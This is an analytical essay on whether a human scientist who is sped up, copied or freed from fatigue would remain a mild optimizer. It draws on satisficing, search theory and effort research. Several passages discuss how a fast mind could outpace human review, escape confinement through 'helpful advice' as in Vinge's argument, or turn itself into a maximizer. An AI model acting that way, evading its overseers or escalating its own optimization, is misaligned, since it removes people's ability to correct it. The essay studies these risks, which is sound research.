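# Would a sped-up or massively copied human scientist remain a mild optimizer?

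## The thought experiment and what "mild" means

The sped-up scientist is a thought experiment about the safety of very capable minds. It starts with a competent, ordinarily decent researcher and removes three limits on the work without changing the researcher's psychology. The researcher thinks many times faster than a human brain allows, exists in as many copies as the hardware can run, and neither tires nor dies. The copies have the same talents and goals as the original. The question is whether removing those limits would by itself make the work dangerous.

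Scientists solve hard problems, usually without pushing any one goal to its extreme. A chemist looking for a better catalyst tries a few dozen candidates, finds one that works well, writes up the result and moves on to something else. She does not take over the university's budget to test the remaining million. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that would do the equivalent. The chemist's restraint may be part of her character, in which case it should survive a faster brain, or she may only lack the time and staff to go further.

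### Where the scenario comes from

*If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, removes all three limits. An "upload", or emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to think and act as that person would. Hanson supposed that researchers learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses or cells, before they know how to write a human-level mind from scratch. They reproduce the units and connections of one brain in a computer, and the resulting program responds to a given input much as the original would. Hanson compared this to porting software to a new machine without understanding it. The thought experiment can hold psychology fixed because people who do not understand a mind cannot do much to redesign it, so they get the same sort of person with the same sort of motives.

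The rest follows from ordinary facts about software. Faster hardware runs the person faster. A saved backup that can be loaded into a new machine after an accident makes the person close to immortal. Anyone who can read out the state of an emulated brain can also write it into a second machine, creating two identical minds that diverge as their experiences differ. Hanson expected copying to matter most, but he was writing about wages and population growth, with a contract lawyer as his example, so he did not ask how hard an emulated scientist would push on a research goal.

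In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished speed superintelligence from collective superintelligence. His speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, only much faster (EA Forum, *Speed superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any present system across many general fields (EA Forum, *Collective superintelligence*). *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) repeats Bostrom's figures for speed. An emulation running at 10,000 times human speed would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

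Speed and copying increase the amount of thinking in different ways. Let s be the speed-up factor (hours of thinking per hour of outside time), N the number of copies and T the outside time. The group does s × N × T of thinking in total, but no single train of thought runs longer than s × T, even if the copies hand it from one to another. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, notes that extra researchers help only where they can split a task into parts, and that they have to spend time communicating, which one fast mind avoids. Bostrom had another category, quality superintelligence, for minds that can do intellectual tasks no human can manage in practice. The thought experiment excludes it at the start, but it could emerge later, since on Bostrom's account each kind of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others.

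A more recent version replaces emulations with AI systems. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of instances of one model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million instances at fifty times human speed would do 50 million researcher-years of thinking in a calendar year, while the longest single line of thought would cover fifty years. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei cautioned that the motives of such geniuses could range from complete obedience to something strange and alien. The sped-up scientist is a narrower case, because its motives are assumed to be those of a decent human being and only the effect of scale is in question.

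The stipulation is shaky where it removes fatigue and mortality. Speeding up or copying a brain leaves the mind as it was, at least at first, but fatigue is partly a state of mind, and so is the knowledge that life is short. A researcher who never tires and does not expect to die already differs psychologically from the one in the laboratory, and the thought experiment has to treat those differences as part of the removed limits.

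### Mild optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities for elements that score high on some objective. A scientist fits this definition whenever she compares hypotheses, molecules or experimental designs. Optimizers differ in how hard they search. At one extreme, a maximizer always takes the highest-scoring option it can find.

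Mild optimization describes the other end. Its standard example comes from Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). Someone asks a general-purpose AI to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints one car pink and stops. It does not fill the galaxies with pink cars, and it is not driven to improve the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score. Taylor et al. (2016), in a survey of open problems in alignment, describe the aim as achieving goals "pretty well, with pretty high probability", using plans that are clever but not as clever as possible.

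Mildness is about how hard an agent tries, whatever its goal, so it is different from having a harmless goal. An AI told to paint the car with as little impact as possible might take minimizing impact to an extreme. In an example from Taylor et al., a system penalized for side effects spends all its resources on discreetly keeping bystanders from noticing its work. An overzealous optimizer finds whatever flaw its goal contains, but a mild one is less likely to exploit the flaw because it doesn't try as hard.

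### Why a capped goal is not enough

Giving a maximizer a goal it can finish does not limit its effort. Suppose an AI's utility (the number it tries to raise) is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that further pink cars add nothing. The AI can never be quite certain that a car is pink, and its expected utility equals the probability of success. It therefore prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of one pink car to a plan with a 0.999 chance. It will apply another coat, guard the car and test its own cameras for faults. As long as using more energy always makes success a little more likely, it has a reason to use all the energy it can reach.

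The same is true of laboratory work. A toxicologist who cared only about correctly judging whether a compound is poisonous would always have a reason to run one more replication. Real toxicologists stop once they meet a conventional standard of evidence, so something other than the finite goal must make them stop.

A natural candidate for the meaning of "mild" is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that meets a set standard. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) quotes Simon as saying that the decision-maker examines alternatives in sequence and takes "the first satisfactory alternative". Simon's rationale was that people have limited powers of processing information, and settling for a good-enough choice keeps the amount of computation reasonable. The thought experiment removes this rationale by making computation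 plentiful. The habit might persist anyway, but Simon's theory is no basis for assuming that it would.

Satisficing also permits extreme plans, because its threshold only rules out plans that are too unlikely to succeed. Suppose the painter accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success. A plan with a 0.99999999 chance passes too, however extreme its methods. Which plan the satisficer chooses then depends on the order in which it considers them. Taylor et al. describe a clever system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physics allows, and that plan qualifies. Human scientists are probably mild partly because of search order, since the methods that come to mind first are the ones they learned in training.

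Stuart Armstrong took the argument a step further. His claim, as the title *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) has it, is that a satisficer able to change itself has an easy way to meet its target: become a maximizer and let the maximizer find the plan. If U is the utility in question, then

E(U, given an agent that maximizes U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U),

because the maximizer by definition makes the choice with the highest expected U, and the satisficer sometimes does not. A commenter on the post supplied a small example. Sally needs an expected nine paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can refuse in order to receive ten. As a satisficer she knows she will take the nine, so her expectation is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten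 and expect exactly nine. Her modest target is reachable only if she stops being modest.

Other commenters raised fairly strong objections. Sally could get the same result without changing her nature by choosing a whole strategy in advance, though she would then be acting like a maximizer anyway. A satisficer already above its threshold has no need to change. And grand plans provoke opposition, so an agent that wants to reliably get nine paperclips may do better with small requests. These replies count against the idea that satisficers must turn into maximizers, but they don't show that the satisficing rule forbids it. In Arbital's terms, satisficing is consistent on reflection but not stable, because the agent approves of both its own way of choosing and a maximizer's.

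### Three tests of mildness

The Arbital entry contains no formal definition, but its examples yield three conditions. A mild agent:

1. stops at a good-enough result;
2. does not search out extreme options;
3. does not build a stronger optimizer to do the job.

An agent can meet some of these conditions and fail others, so one test is not enough. The toxicologist who replicates experiments forever by textbook methods never stops, though no single experiment is extreme. A researcher who finds a drastic shortcut and uses it only once stops promptly but still does the damage. The condition about stronger optimizers covers delegation. In Arbital's example, a sufficiently advanced human intelligence at some point "gets lazy" and builds an AI to do the work, because building it takes only a bounded effort. That person has tried no harder than necessary, but the AI may not be similarly restrained.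 Delegating to another mild optimizer, however, could count as mild.

The tests can settle clear cases, but they don't measure how hard something optimizes. Taylor et al. pointed out that nobody yet knew how to penalize "optimizing too hard" because nobody knew how to measure optimization. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted set of options, is one attempt at a more exact rule. The loose tests are still more useful for human researchers, because people don't have a stated utility function.

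### One researcher and the whole system

Whether each scientist would stay mild is a separate question from whether their combined work would, and the answers can differ. Suppose a thousand copies of the chemist each look for a good catalyst and stop at the first satisfactory one. If a manager then tests all thousand catalysts and keeps the top scorer, the laboratory has selected the best of a thousand even though every chemist stopped at good enough. The reverse can also happen, as when a budget committee ends the project of an obsessive researcher who would never have stopped unprompted.

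Hanson's economics includes a population-level version of this. Most emulations might refuse to copy themselves to work for very low wages. But if a few capable ones agree, and investors pay for the copies, those copies soon make up most of the workforce. Their values become dominant because the mix of people has changed, without any individual's values changing.

Large numbers also make rare lapses likely. If each of a million researchers had an independent one-in-a-million chance of building a dangerous optimizer, the chance that at least one would build it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Copies of a single person are not independent, however, so they may all refuse for the same reason or all give in to the same temptation. Evidence of the original's good character does not establish which would happen.

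### What depends on the answer

If such scientists stay mild, individually and as a system, then a large amount of ordinary human thinking can solve very hard problems without anyone running a dangerous maximizer. Some people want to apply this idea to AI safety itself. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan to develop an AI of at least expert level in AI research, use it to solve alignment, and then deploy a safe general system. Supporters hope that research is a narrower task than general intelligence and so easier to make safe. The post endorses using AI in safety research but rejects the plan as stated, comparing it to waiting for a *deus ex machina*. Mildness would address the fear that the research effort itself becomes a hazard, though a mild researcher can still be wrong.

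If the scientists do not stay mild, human decency at normal scale is weak evidence of safety at large scale. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Wei Dai compared human values to machine-learning systems, which tend to have problems when their circumstances change. Dai argued that even well-meaning AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. A scientist turned into a million fast copies would be in that position immediately.

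Taylor et al. observed that many AI systems of their time were mild optimizers because they lacked resources and capabilities, and that this becomes harder to rely on as the systems improve. The same may be true of the chemist. She built her good record with one brain, one body and perhaps forty working years. Within those limits, a restrained person behaves much like someone who lacks the means to be unrestrained. To tell them apart, we need cases in which one of the limits has loosened.

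## Running one mind faster

Speed is a convenient limit to loosen first, because running a mind faster seems to change nothing else about the person. A scientist sped up by a factor of 1,000 would get through a year of thinking in about 8.8 hours, roughly one working day. While an outside reviewer spent an hour on the scientist's latest report, the scientist would experience about 42 days.

| Speed-up factor | Outside time for one subjective year | Subjective length of one outside hour |
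|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73 days | 5 hours |
| 100 | 3.7 days | 4.2 days |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 42 days |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 1.1 years |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 114 years |

Bostrom also described how the outside world would look to a fast mind, in a passage that Milan quotes. At 10,000 times human speed, you would see a friend drop a teacup and watch it sink toward the carpet for several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap. "Several hours" is an overestimate, because a cup falls one metre in about 0.45 seconds, which would feel like an hour and a quarter. If the shop took two days to deliver the replacement, it would arrive 55 subjective years later.

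Extra time is also useful only within the limits of what a mind can do. Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that speed alone gives only "weak superhumanity". He imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. A chemist is better placed than the dog because she can already do chemistry and can build on her own notes, as her whole profession does. Speed lets her do more of what human chemists can achieve, but it won't help her solve a problem that needs an idea no human could have.

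### Thinking is only part of the job

A research project is partly thinking and partly waiting for reactions to finish, cultures to grow and suppliers to deliver. Let p be the share of the project's original duration that consists of thinking. If thinking runs s times faster and nothing else changes, a project that used to take one unit of time takes (1 − p) + p/s, so

overall gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

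If a fraction p of the work is sped up by a factor of s, Amdahl's law gives the overall gain as 1/((1 − p) + p/s). With p = 0.9 and s = 1,000, the gain is 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 10. The gain never exceeds 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes.

| Share of thinking (p) | Gain at s = 10 | Gain at s = 1,000 | Gain at s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
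| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

Suppose the chemist has a job that takes nine days of thinking and one day of waiting for a reaction. At 1,000 times human speed, the thinking takes 13 minutes, but the reaction still takes a day, which she experiences as 2.7 years.

The formula helps test forecasts of very fast progress. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI that can meaningfully substitute for human research labor would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Compressing thirty years into one requires a 30-fold speedup, so waiting could take up at most a thirtieth of the original time. Mathematics and much of software meet that condition. Drug trials meet it only if researchers run many of them side by side or find ways to do without some.

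Emulation research itself has the same problem. The dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan to produce human uploads before 2040 and run AI safety researchers faster, instead of trying to make them more productive at normal speed. When discussing how much AI could accelerate the plan, one participant named building physical things, running experiments and working out what the team had missed as the main obstacles, of which only the last is mostly thinking.

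The operators can pause the chemist's program until the reaction finishes, so that she doesn't experience the 2.7-year wait. If she stays awake, she will probably replace some experiments with calculation, which raises p and lets her make better use of her speed. This also changes the kind of science she does, because she can develop a theory for years before a result contradicts it, whereas at normal speed an experiment corrects her theories every few days.

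Speed also makes outside resources more valuable to her. Once she runs at 1,000 times human speed, another thousandfold increase would raise her output by about 1 percent, but halving her waiting time would almost double it. She gains much more from a second reactor, more technicians or priority in the queue than from thinking even faster. An ordinary ambition to finish the project therefore gives her a stronger reason to seek control of equipment, though a mild researcher might still decline to act on it.

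### How fast could an emulation run?

Existing simulations at human scale run much slower than a brain does, although raw hardware speeds make large speedups look plausible. *Superintelligence 5* summarizes Bostrom as saying that digital components run ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. But a single component does very little of a brain's work.

*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews two large brain simulations. One team modeled the human cerebellum, the region that holds most of the brain's neurons, on 82,944 nodes of Japan's K supercomputer. The simulation contained 68 billion neurons and ran 578 times slower than real time. Another team simulated a whole brain of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, so a year of thought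 would take at least 65 years.

Neither model emulates a particular person. The teams used simplified neurons and estimated the wiring from anatomical averages or coarse brain scans, because nobody has mapped a whole human brain synapse by synapse. The largest human sample imaged in enough detail for dense mapping measures about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and experts had proofread only 104 of the cells in the original release.

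Zanichelli and colleagues estimate hardware needs for two reference designs, one with very simple neurons and one with moderately detailed ones. Both also omit long-term plasticity, the lasting change in synapses that lets a brain learn. A scientist emulated this way could not remember this week's results next week. If engineers add plasticity but get its rules slightly wrong, the errors might change the emulation's mood and judgment, much as long-term drug use changes a person's. The assumption that psychology stays fixed could then fail even before anyone speeds up the emulation.

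If engineers solve those problems, one emulation would need between 10,000 and 40,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, a processor common in AI datacenters. This rough estimate is based on the more detailed design, with plasticity added, and already assumes an efficient program that updates most synapses only when a signal arrives. Memory determines the number of chips, because each chip holds 80 gigabytes and the state of some 170 trillion synapses fills roughly one to 3.5 petabytes, depending on how many weak synapses the engineers can safely drop. At $2 per chip-hour, one emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

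The time step limits the speed. The program simulates the neurons in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and every chip has to finish its calculations and exchange signals before the next step begins. Running at N times real time leaves 100/N microseconds of outside time for each step. With 20,000 chips, each handles about 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to do the calculations for a step. At five times real time, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 microseconds for exchanging signals. At ten times real time, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is less than the calculations take.

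Using more chips would reduce each chip's share of the neurons, but it would raise the price and require more communication between chips. At 100 times real time, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and come back. At a million times, light travels only three centimetres in a step. A well-designed program could ease these limits by synchronizing distant chips less often, since signals between distant parts of a brain take milliseconds, and specialized hardware might ease them further. Ordinary progress in chips helps less than one might expect. Zanichelli and colleagues note that peak processing power has grown about threefold every two years, while the bandwidth between chips has grown only 1.4-fold.

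Literal emulation is therefore still far from producing a sped-up human scientist. The fastest existing human-scale simulation would have to run about 65,000 times faster to reach 1,000 times the speed of a biological brain, and it would still not be a person. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the first emulation models of fruit flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, but human ones would require enormous investment. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

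Even then, the first working emulation might run at five times human speed or less. On 20,000 chips, a year of its continuous thought would take 73 days and cost about $70 million. An hour-long meeting with a supervisor would feel like five hours to the emulation, which is tedious but manageable. The speedups of 10 to 100 times in Amodei's "country of geniuses" apply to AI systems, which do not have to reproduce a brain step by step. Speedups of 1,000 times or more are still worth examining because they make the effects of speed easy to see.

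### Does speed add new aims?

There is a fairly strong argument that speed alone does not change the chemist's behavior. A program goes through the same sequence of states on a fast processor as on a slow one. If engineers put her in a simulated laboratory with simulated colleagues and run the whole thing 1,000 times faster, she cannot tell. She makes the same decisions and stops at the same points. Speed can change her behavior only by making her faster relative to the people and things she deals with.

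In his argument about confinement, Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in a house, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Almost anyone would want to get out, so the prisoners need no strange new goal, and their speed gives them time to work out a plan. A decent scientist may not want to escape, but she does want to finish her project and keep her laboratory open, and speed gives her more time to find ways around anyone who obstructs her.

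A sped-up scientist might not stay mild even if speed adds no new aims, as may well be true, because some of her restraint comes from other people. A supervisor asks why she is still working on the catalyst, a referee objects to an experiment, and a safety officer closes a room. If such checks happen c times per outside year and she runs s times faster, she meets them c/s times per subjective year. At a factor of 1,000, an annual inspection comes once in 1,000 subjective years, and a three-month journal review lasts 250. If her supervisor goes home at five and returns at nine the next morning, she spends about 1.8 subjective years alone.

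Constant contact would not solve this. Even if a colleague talked to her around the clock, she would get only 8.8 hours of conversation per subjective year, and each half-second word would last more than eight minutes for her. Long isolation might eventually change her values, but the loss of correction matters even if it doesn't. A chemist who has always stopped when the grant ran out or a co-author asked for the draft will get those signals much less often, so her habit of stopping at a good-enough result, one of the three tests, will weaken first. She will also do worse on the test about extreme options when nobody looks at a drastic plan until she has spent years getting used to it.

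*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an uploaded human as very powerful and disconnected from humanity, yet aligned or mostly aligned in a sense. However, this human gains power by modifying herself as well as by running faster. Editing her own mind may give her new aims, so the example is weak evidence about the effects of speed alone.

The slowness of physical work helps the overseers somewhat. If 10 percent of each project is still waiting, the chemist finishes projects about ten times faster, so the safety office has ten times as many to inspect rather than a thousand times as many. Making a dangerous compound still requires deliveries and days of laboratory work, and somebody may notice in that time. This protection disappears when the action is digital, because she can write and release software at nearly her own speed. Even for laboratory work, an inspector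 with one hour to read a proposal may face an argument that took the chemist years to prepare.

Overseers can also do some of their thinking in advance. As *Superintelligence 5* observes, organizations tend to move slowly compared with their members, but a shop can respond to a theft as quickly as any individual because it already has procedures and an employee in place. A laboratory could likewise set spending caps and automatic locks that work at machine speed. Such rules cover only the cases somebody foresaw, and a scientist with decades between inspections will run into many others, even if she never looks for loopholes.

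### Slowing down for the overseers

A natural reply is to let the scientist think quickly but pause her until her overseers catch up. Suppose she thinks for B subjective hours and then waits while the overseers spend R outside hours on a review. Her effective speed-up factor is

B / (B/s + R).

If s = 1,000 and a one-hour review follows each week of thinking (168 hours), she averages about 144 times human speed. Faster hardware could raise this to at most 168, because review already takes up most of the time. If the overseers can manage only one such review per calendar day, she averages 7 times human speed. That is still faster than the roughly fivefold speed that looks feasible for a literal emulation, so a review after each week of thought would hardly slow such an emulation down.

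The pause barely affects the scientist, who experiences no delay while her program is stopped. Her employer loses output, though, and a less careful competitor could skip the pause. Vinge made a similar objection to building rules into a superhuman mind. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the system clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favor the more dangerous version.

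The strength of that pressure depends on the kind of work. For a laboratory project with p = 0.9, reducing the speed-up factor from 1,000 to 144 lowers the overall gain only from 9.9 to 9.4, a loss of about 5 percent, and perhaps less if the overseers do their reviews while a reaction is running. For a project with p = 0.999, such as a large piece of software, the same reduction cuts the gain from 500 to about 126. Review therefore slows purely digital work far more than experimental work, yet digital work is where overseers need the pauses most, because it lacks the physical delays that give people time to notice a mistake in an experiment.

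## When a tireless researcher stops

A sped-up chemist who meets an inspector once in many subjective years has to decide for herself when a catalyst is good enough. People stop searching partly because they like what they have found and partly because looking further isn't worth the trouble. A faster, tireless chemist could easily still be satisfied with the same result, but the trouble of looking further might mostly disappear, because speed, copying and freedom from fatigue all reduce it. How much longer she would search depends on which reason stopped her before.

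### Two theories of stopping

In Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, people stop searching because they have found something satisfactory. His example in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) is someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable and takes the first offer of at least that much. He called such a threshold an "aspiration level", a term he borrowed from psychology. Any sensible seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon pointed out that offers often arrive one at a time, in which case the seller never gets to compare the two. He added that simply dividing prices into good and bad may be a fair approximation for someone who cares less and less about each extra dollar.

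If the chemist's aspiration level is fixed, removing her limits does not change how many candidates she tries. When one candidate in ten meets her standard, she tries ten on average. At normal speed that might take ten weeks. If the work is all thinking and she runs 1,000 times faster, it takes less than two hours, and then she stops.

The rival theory comes from the economics of search, where people stop because of cost. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagined Pandora facing a row of closed boxes. Each holds an unknown prize and costs a fee to open, and she may keep only the best prize she finds. Weitzman proved that she does best by giving each box a "reservation price" and stopping once her best prize exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. If the boxes are all alike and she learns their contents at once, the reservation price r solves

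E[max(X − r, 0)] = c,

which is the form that *Competitive Information Design for Pandora's Box* (2021) uses. Here X is the result of the next try and c is the cost of making it. The left side is the expected improvement from one more try for someone who already holds r. A worse result adds nothing, because she keeps the better one. She goes on as long as the expected improvement exceeds the cost, so r is the lowest result worth accepting.

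How far r rises as c falls depends on how often exceptional results occur. If results follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance of beating x is e^(−x) and the expected improvement over r is e^(−r), so r = ln(1/c). Each try has a chance c of reaching r, so the chemist needs 1/c tries on average. In a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and exponent 2, a few results are far better than the rest. The chance of beating x is 1/x² and the expected improvement over r is 1/r, so r = 1/c and the chemist needs 1/c² tries on average. Some scores have a ceiling, such as 100 percent for a chemical yield. If results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, r = 1 − √(2c).

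| Distribution of results | r at c = 0.1 | Expected tries | r at c = 0.0001 | Expected tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 2.2 | 0.986 | 71 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.3 | 10 | 9.2 | 10,000 |
| Pareto, minimum 1, exponent 2 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 million |

In the exponential case, a chemist with a fixed standard of 2.3 makes ten tries on average at either cost. A chemist who stops when another try is no longer worth its cost averages ten tries at the higher cost and 10,000 at the lower one, and her average result rises from 3.3 to 10.2. If tries cost her nothing, she never stops in the exponential and Pareto cases, because a better result is always possible.

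The rule is a benchmark and probably doesn't describe how anyone thinks. It assumes that the researcher knows the distribution of results and has an endless supply of candidates. Weitzman also left out learning from related options and trying several at once, both of which are ordinary parts of research. Simon's more basic objection was that people don't generally know their search costs.

### Which costs disappear

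The single number c combines several costs, and the thought experiment removes only some of them. Weitzman's model separates waiting time from the fee, so it shows the effect of speed alone. In his example, a research department can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The interest rate is 10 percent per period.

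Suppose the department has developed alpha and found that it saves 100. Going on to omega would be worth

−20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 100)/1.1² = 85.8,

which is less than the 100 it already has, so the department stops. Now suppose the delay consisted entirely of thinking, and the researchers become so fast that it practically vanishes. Going on is then worth −20 + 128 = 108, and they continue. Their goal and their costs per project are the same as before.

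Weitzman built the example to show that it can be better to try a long shot first, which bears on the test of mildness about extreme options. Alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega, the long shot, only 19.7, yet the department does slightly better by starting with omega (56.3 against 55.9), because alpha is still available if omega fails. An efficient searcher therefore tends to try risky ideas early, whatever her speed. A long shot in this sense may be harmless, but someone who works this way will not stay close to the methods she learned in training.

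Speeding up the chemist does not make thinking feel easier to her, since an hour of hard algebra still feels like an hour even if it takes 3.6 seconds of outside time. Removing her fatigue does make the work feel easier. Copying her reduces what she gives up by continuing to work on the catalyst, since another copy can write the grant application. But a copy cannot enjoy an evening with her friends for her. Boredom, satiety and an interest in other problems also remain unless someone removes them.

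The sources of reluctance that remain limit how much longer she searches, much as waiting limited the gains from speed. Suppose calendar time, fatigue, forgone work and boredom each contribute a quarter of c = 0.1. If the first three vanish, c falls only to 0.025. In the exponential case, r rises from 2.3 to 3.7 and expected tries rise from 10 to 40. In the Pareto case, expected tries rise from 100 to 1,600. The thousandfold reduction in the table would require removing almost every source of reluctance, including the ones that make her recognizably the same person.

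### How people stop in experiments

Laboratory evidence suggests that people have a standard in mind when they search, and that the effort of searching affects it. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) asked New York University students to pick the most valuable item from a list. Each item was a dollar amount written in words as a series of additions and subtractions, so finding its value took some effort. Lists had 10, 20 or 40 items, with three or seven operations each. The students received the value of their picks in two randomly drawn rounds.

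In the basic experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best item almost 38 percent of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 a round, or 17 percent of the maximum. When they chose among 40 items of seven operations each, they missed the best one 65 percent of the time.

Caplin and colleagues ran a version with 76 students to see how people searched. The selection that counted was the one showing at a random moment within two minutes, so students had a reason to keep their current favorite selected. Most worked through the items one by one and stopped once they found an amount above a certain level. This rule correctly described about 86 percent of decisions to stop or continue with the simpler sums and 78 percent with the harder ones, compared with 50 percent by chance. A self-imposed time limit would not explain the pattern, because students who found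 a good item right away stopped quickly.

The estimated stopping levels from the basic experiment show both theories at work:

| Items on the list | Three operations | Seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10.05 | $8.41 |
| 20 | $11.73 | $8.39 |
| 40 | $16.38 | $10.39 |

Students settled for less when the sums were harder, as the cost theory predicts. But they also held out for more when the list was longer, which the optimal rule does not predict. The amounts came from a roughly exponential distribution with a mean of $4, which the students had seen on a graph. Under the rule, the level in dollars is r = 4 ln(4/c), where c is the cost of checking one item. A level of $10.05 therefore implies that checking a simple item costs about 32 cents, while the level of $16.38 implies that it costs less than 7 cents.

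In the random-moment version, later selections were less and less likely to count, so an optimal searcher would have lowered her standard over time. Caplin and colleagues found no sign that the students did this. They suggest that people may be following a rule of thumb, as Simon proposed, and that searching longer in large sets could be a habit from everyday life, where looking around teaches you what is available.

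Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure and found a similarly mixed stopping rule, which combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

This is moderately bad news for the chemist. If people lower their standards when search is hard, they probably raise them when it becomes easy. A larger field of candidates may also raise her standard, even if each candidate is no easier to test than before. But the effects were small and came from hour-long sessions with undergraduates, and no experiment made the sums a thousand times easier. The experiments are good evidence of the direction in which her standard would move, but they don't show how large the change would be.

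### What tiredness does

What a tireless researcher would do depends on what tiredness is. Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, proposed that the feeling of effort reflects what else the mind could be doing, rather than the depletion of some limited resource, as an older view holds. The mental machinery for demanding tasks can serve only a few purposes at once, so using it for one task means giving up the next-best use. On their account, the brain weighs those costs and benefits, and people feel the result as effort, which moves them to put less into the current task.

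If that is right, copying might make work feel easier, since some of the alternatives would no longer need her attention. But copies couldn't take over all of them. *Feeling the force*, a study of simulated workdays, includes daydreaming among the competing activities in its model. Daydreaming is immediately pleasant and always available, and a copy can't do it for the chemist. The model also separates this motivational fatigue from the fatigue of lost sleep, so a researcher who never needs sleep could still get tired of a problem.

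Charney, in *Can tasks be inherently boring?* (2013), argued that Kurzban's theory reverses cause and effect, and that boredom with a task makes the alternatives attractive. One of his examples is Peter, who hates chess and forfeits after ten minutes. Peter would rather be doing almost anything else because chess bores him. Amy, who loves the game, can play for hours without tiring. Charney added that many professors can write for 15 hours without fatigue, while an hour or two of checking footnotes makes nearly any other activity look attractive. In another commentary from the same year, Cohen and Saling asked why people should value the alternatives more and more as they repeat a task. Kurzban's account needs this to explain why multiplying four-digit numbers for days gets steadily harder.

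The resource view also has problems. Much of its support came from experiments on "ego depletion", the idea that using self-control on one task leaves people with less of it for the next. Another commentary in the same set reanalyzed a collection of these experiments, whose average effect had been 0.62 standard deviations. The estimate fell to 0.25 when corrected for unpublished null results by one method, and to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, by another.

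In *When do we experience effort?*, Holton and Holton (2026) argue that effort is what people feel when they resist a signal such as fatigue, pain, boredom or frustration, and that cost is the wrong way to explain it. In one of their examples, you are cycling up a steep hill to a party and learn that Beyoncé has turned up. The party is now worth far more than anything else you could be doing, but your legs still hurt and the climb is still an effort. They also observe that in a heated argument, stopping is hard and continuing takes no effort, even for someone who knows the argument is pointless.

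That last example fits some scientists. Someone absorbed in a problem may find it harder to stop working than to continue, and fatigue may be the main reason she goes to bed. If so, removing fatigue would change her behavior a great deal, but it would have little effect on a bored researcher, who has other reasons to quit.

Fatigue seems to make work more burdensome without changing the goal. *Fatigue Symptoms Influence Effort-Based Decision-Making in Major Depressive Disorder* compared people with depression and healthy volunteers. Those who reported more fatigue were increasingly unwilling to choose demanding tasks as the required effort rose, but the researchers found no evidence that they cared less about the reward. In the search rule, fatigue raises c and leaves X unchanged. However, the study compared people who differed in fatigue, and removing fatigue from one person could have other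 effects.

Some evidence also suggests that reducing fatigue need not make people more willing to work. Soutschek and Tobler (2020), in *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and fatigue*, used magnetic stimulation to disrupt a region at the front of the brain before people chose whether to do a memory task. The disruption reduced the fatigue that built up over repeated effort, according to their model of people's choices. But it also made people discount rewards more heavily when they had to work for them.

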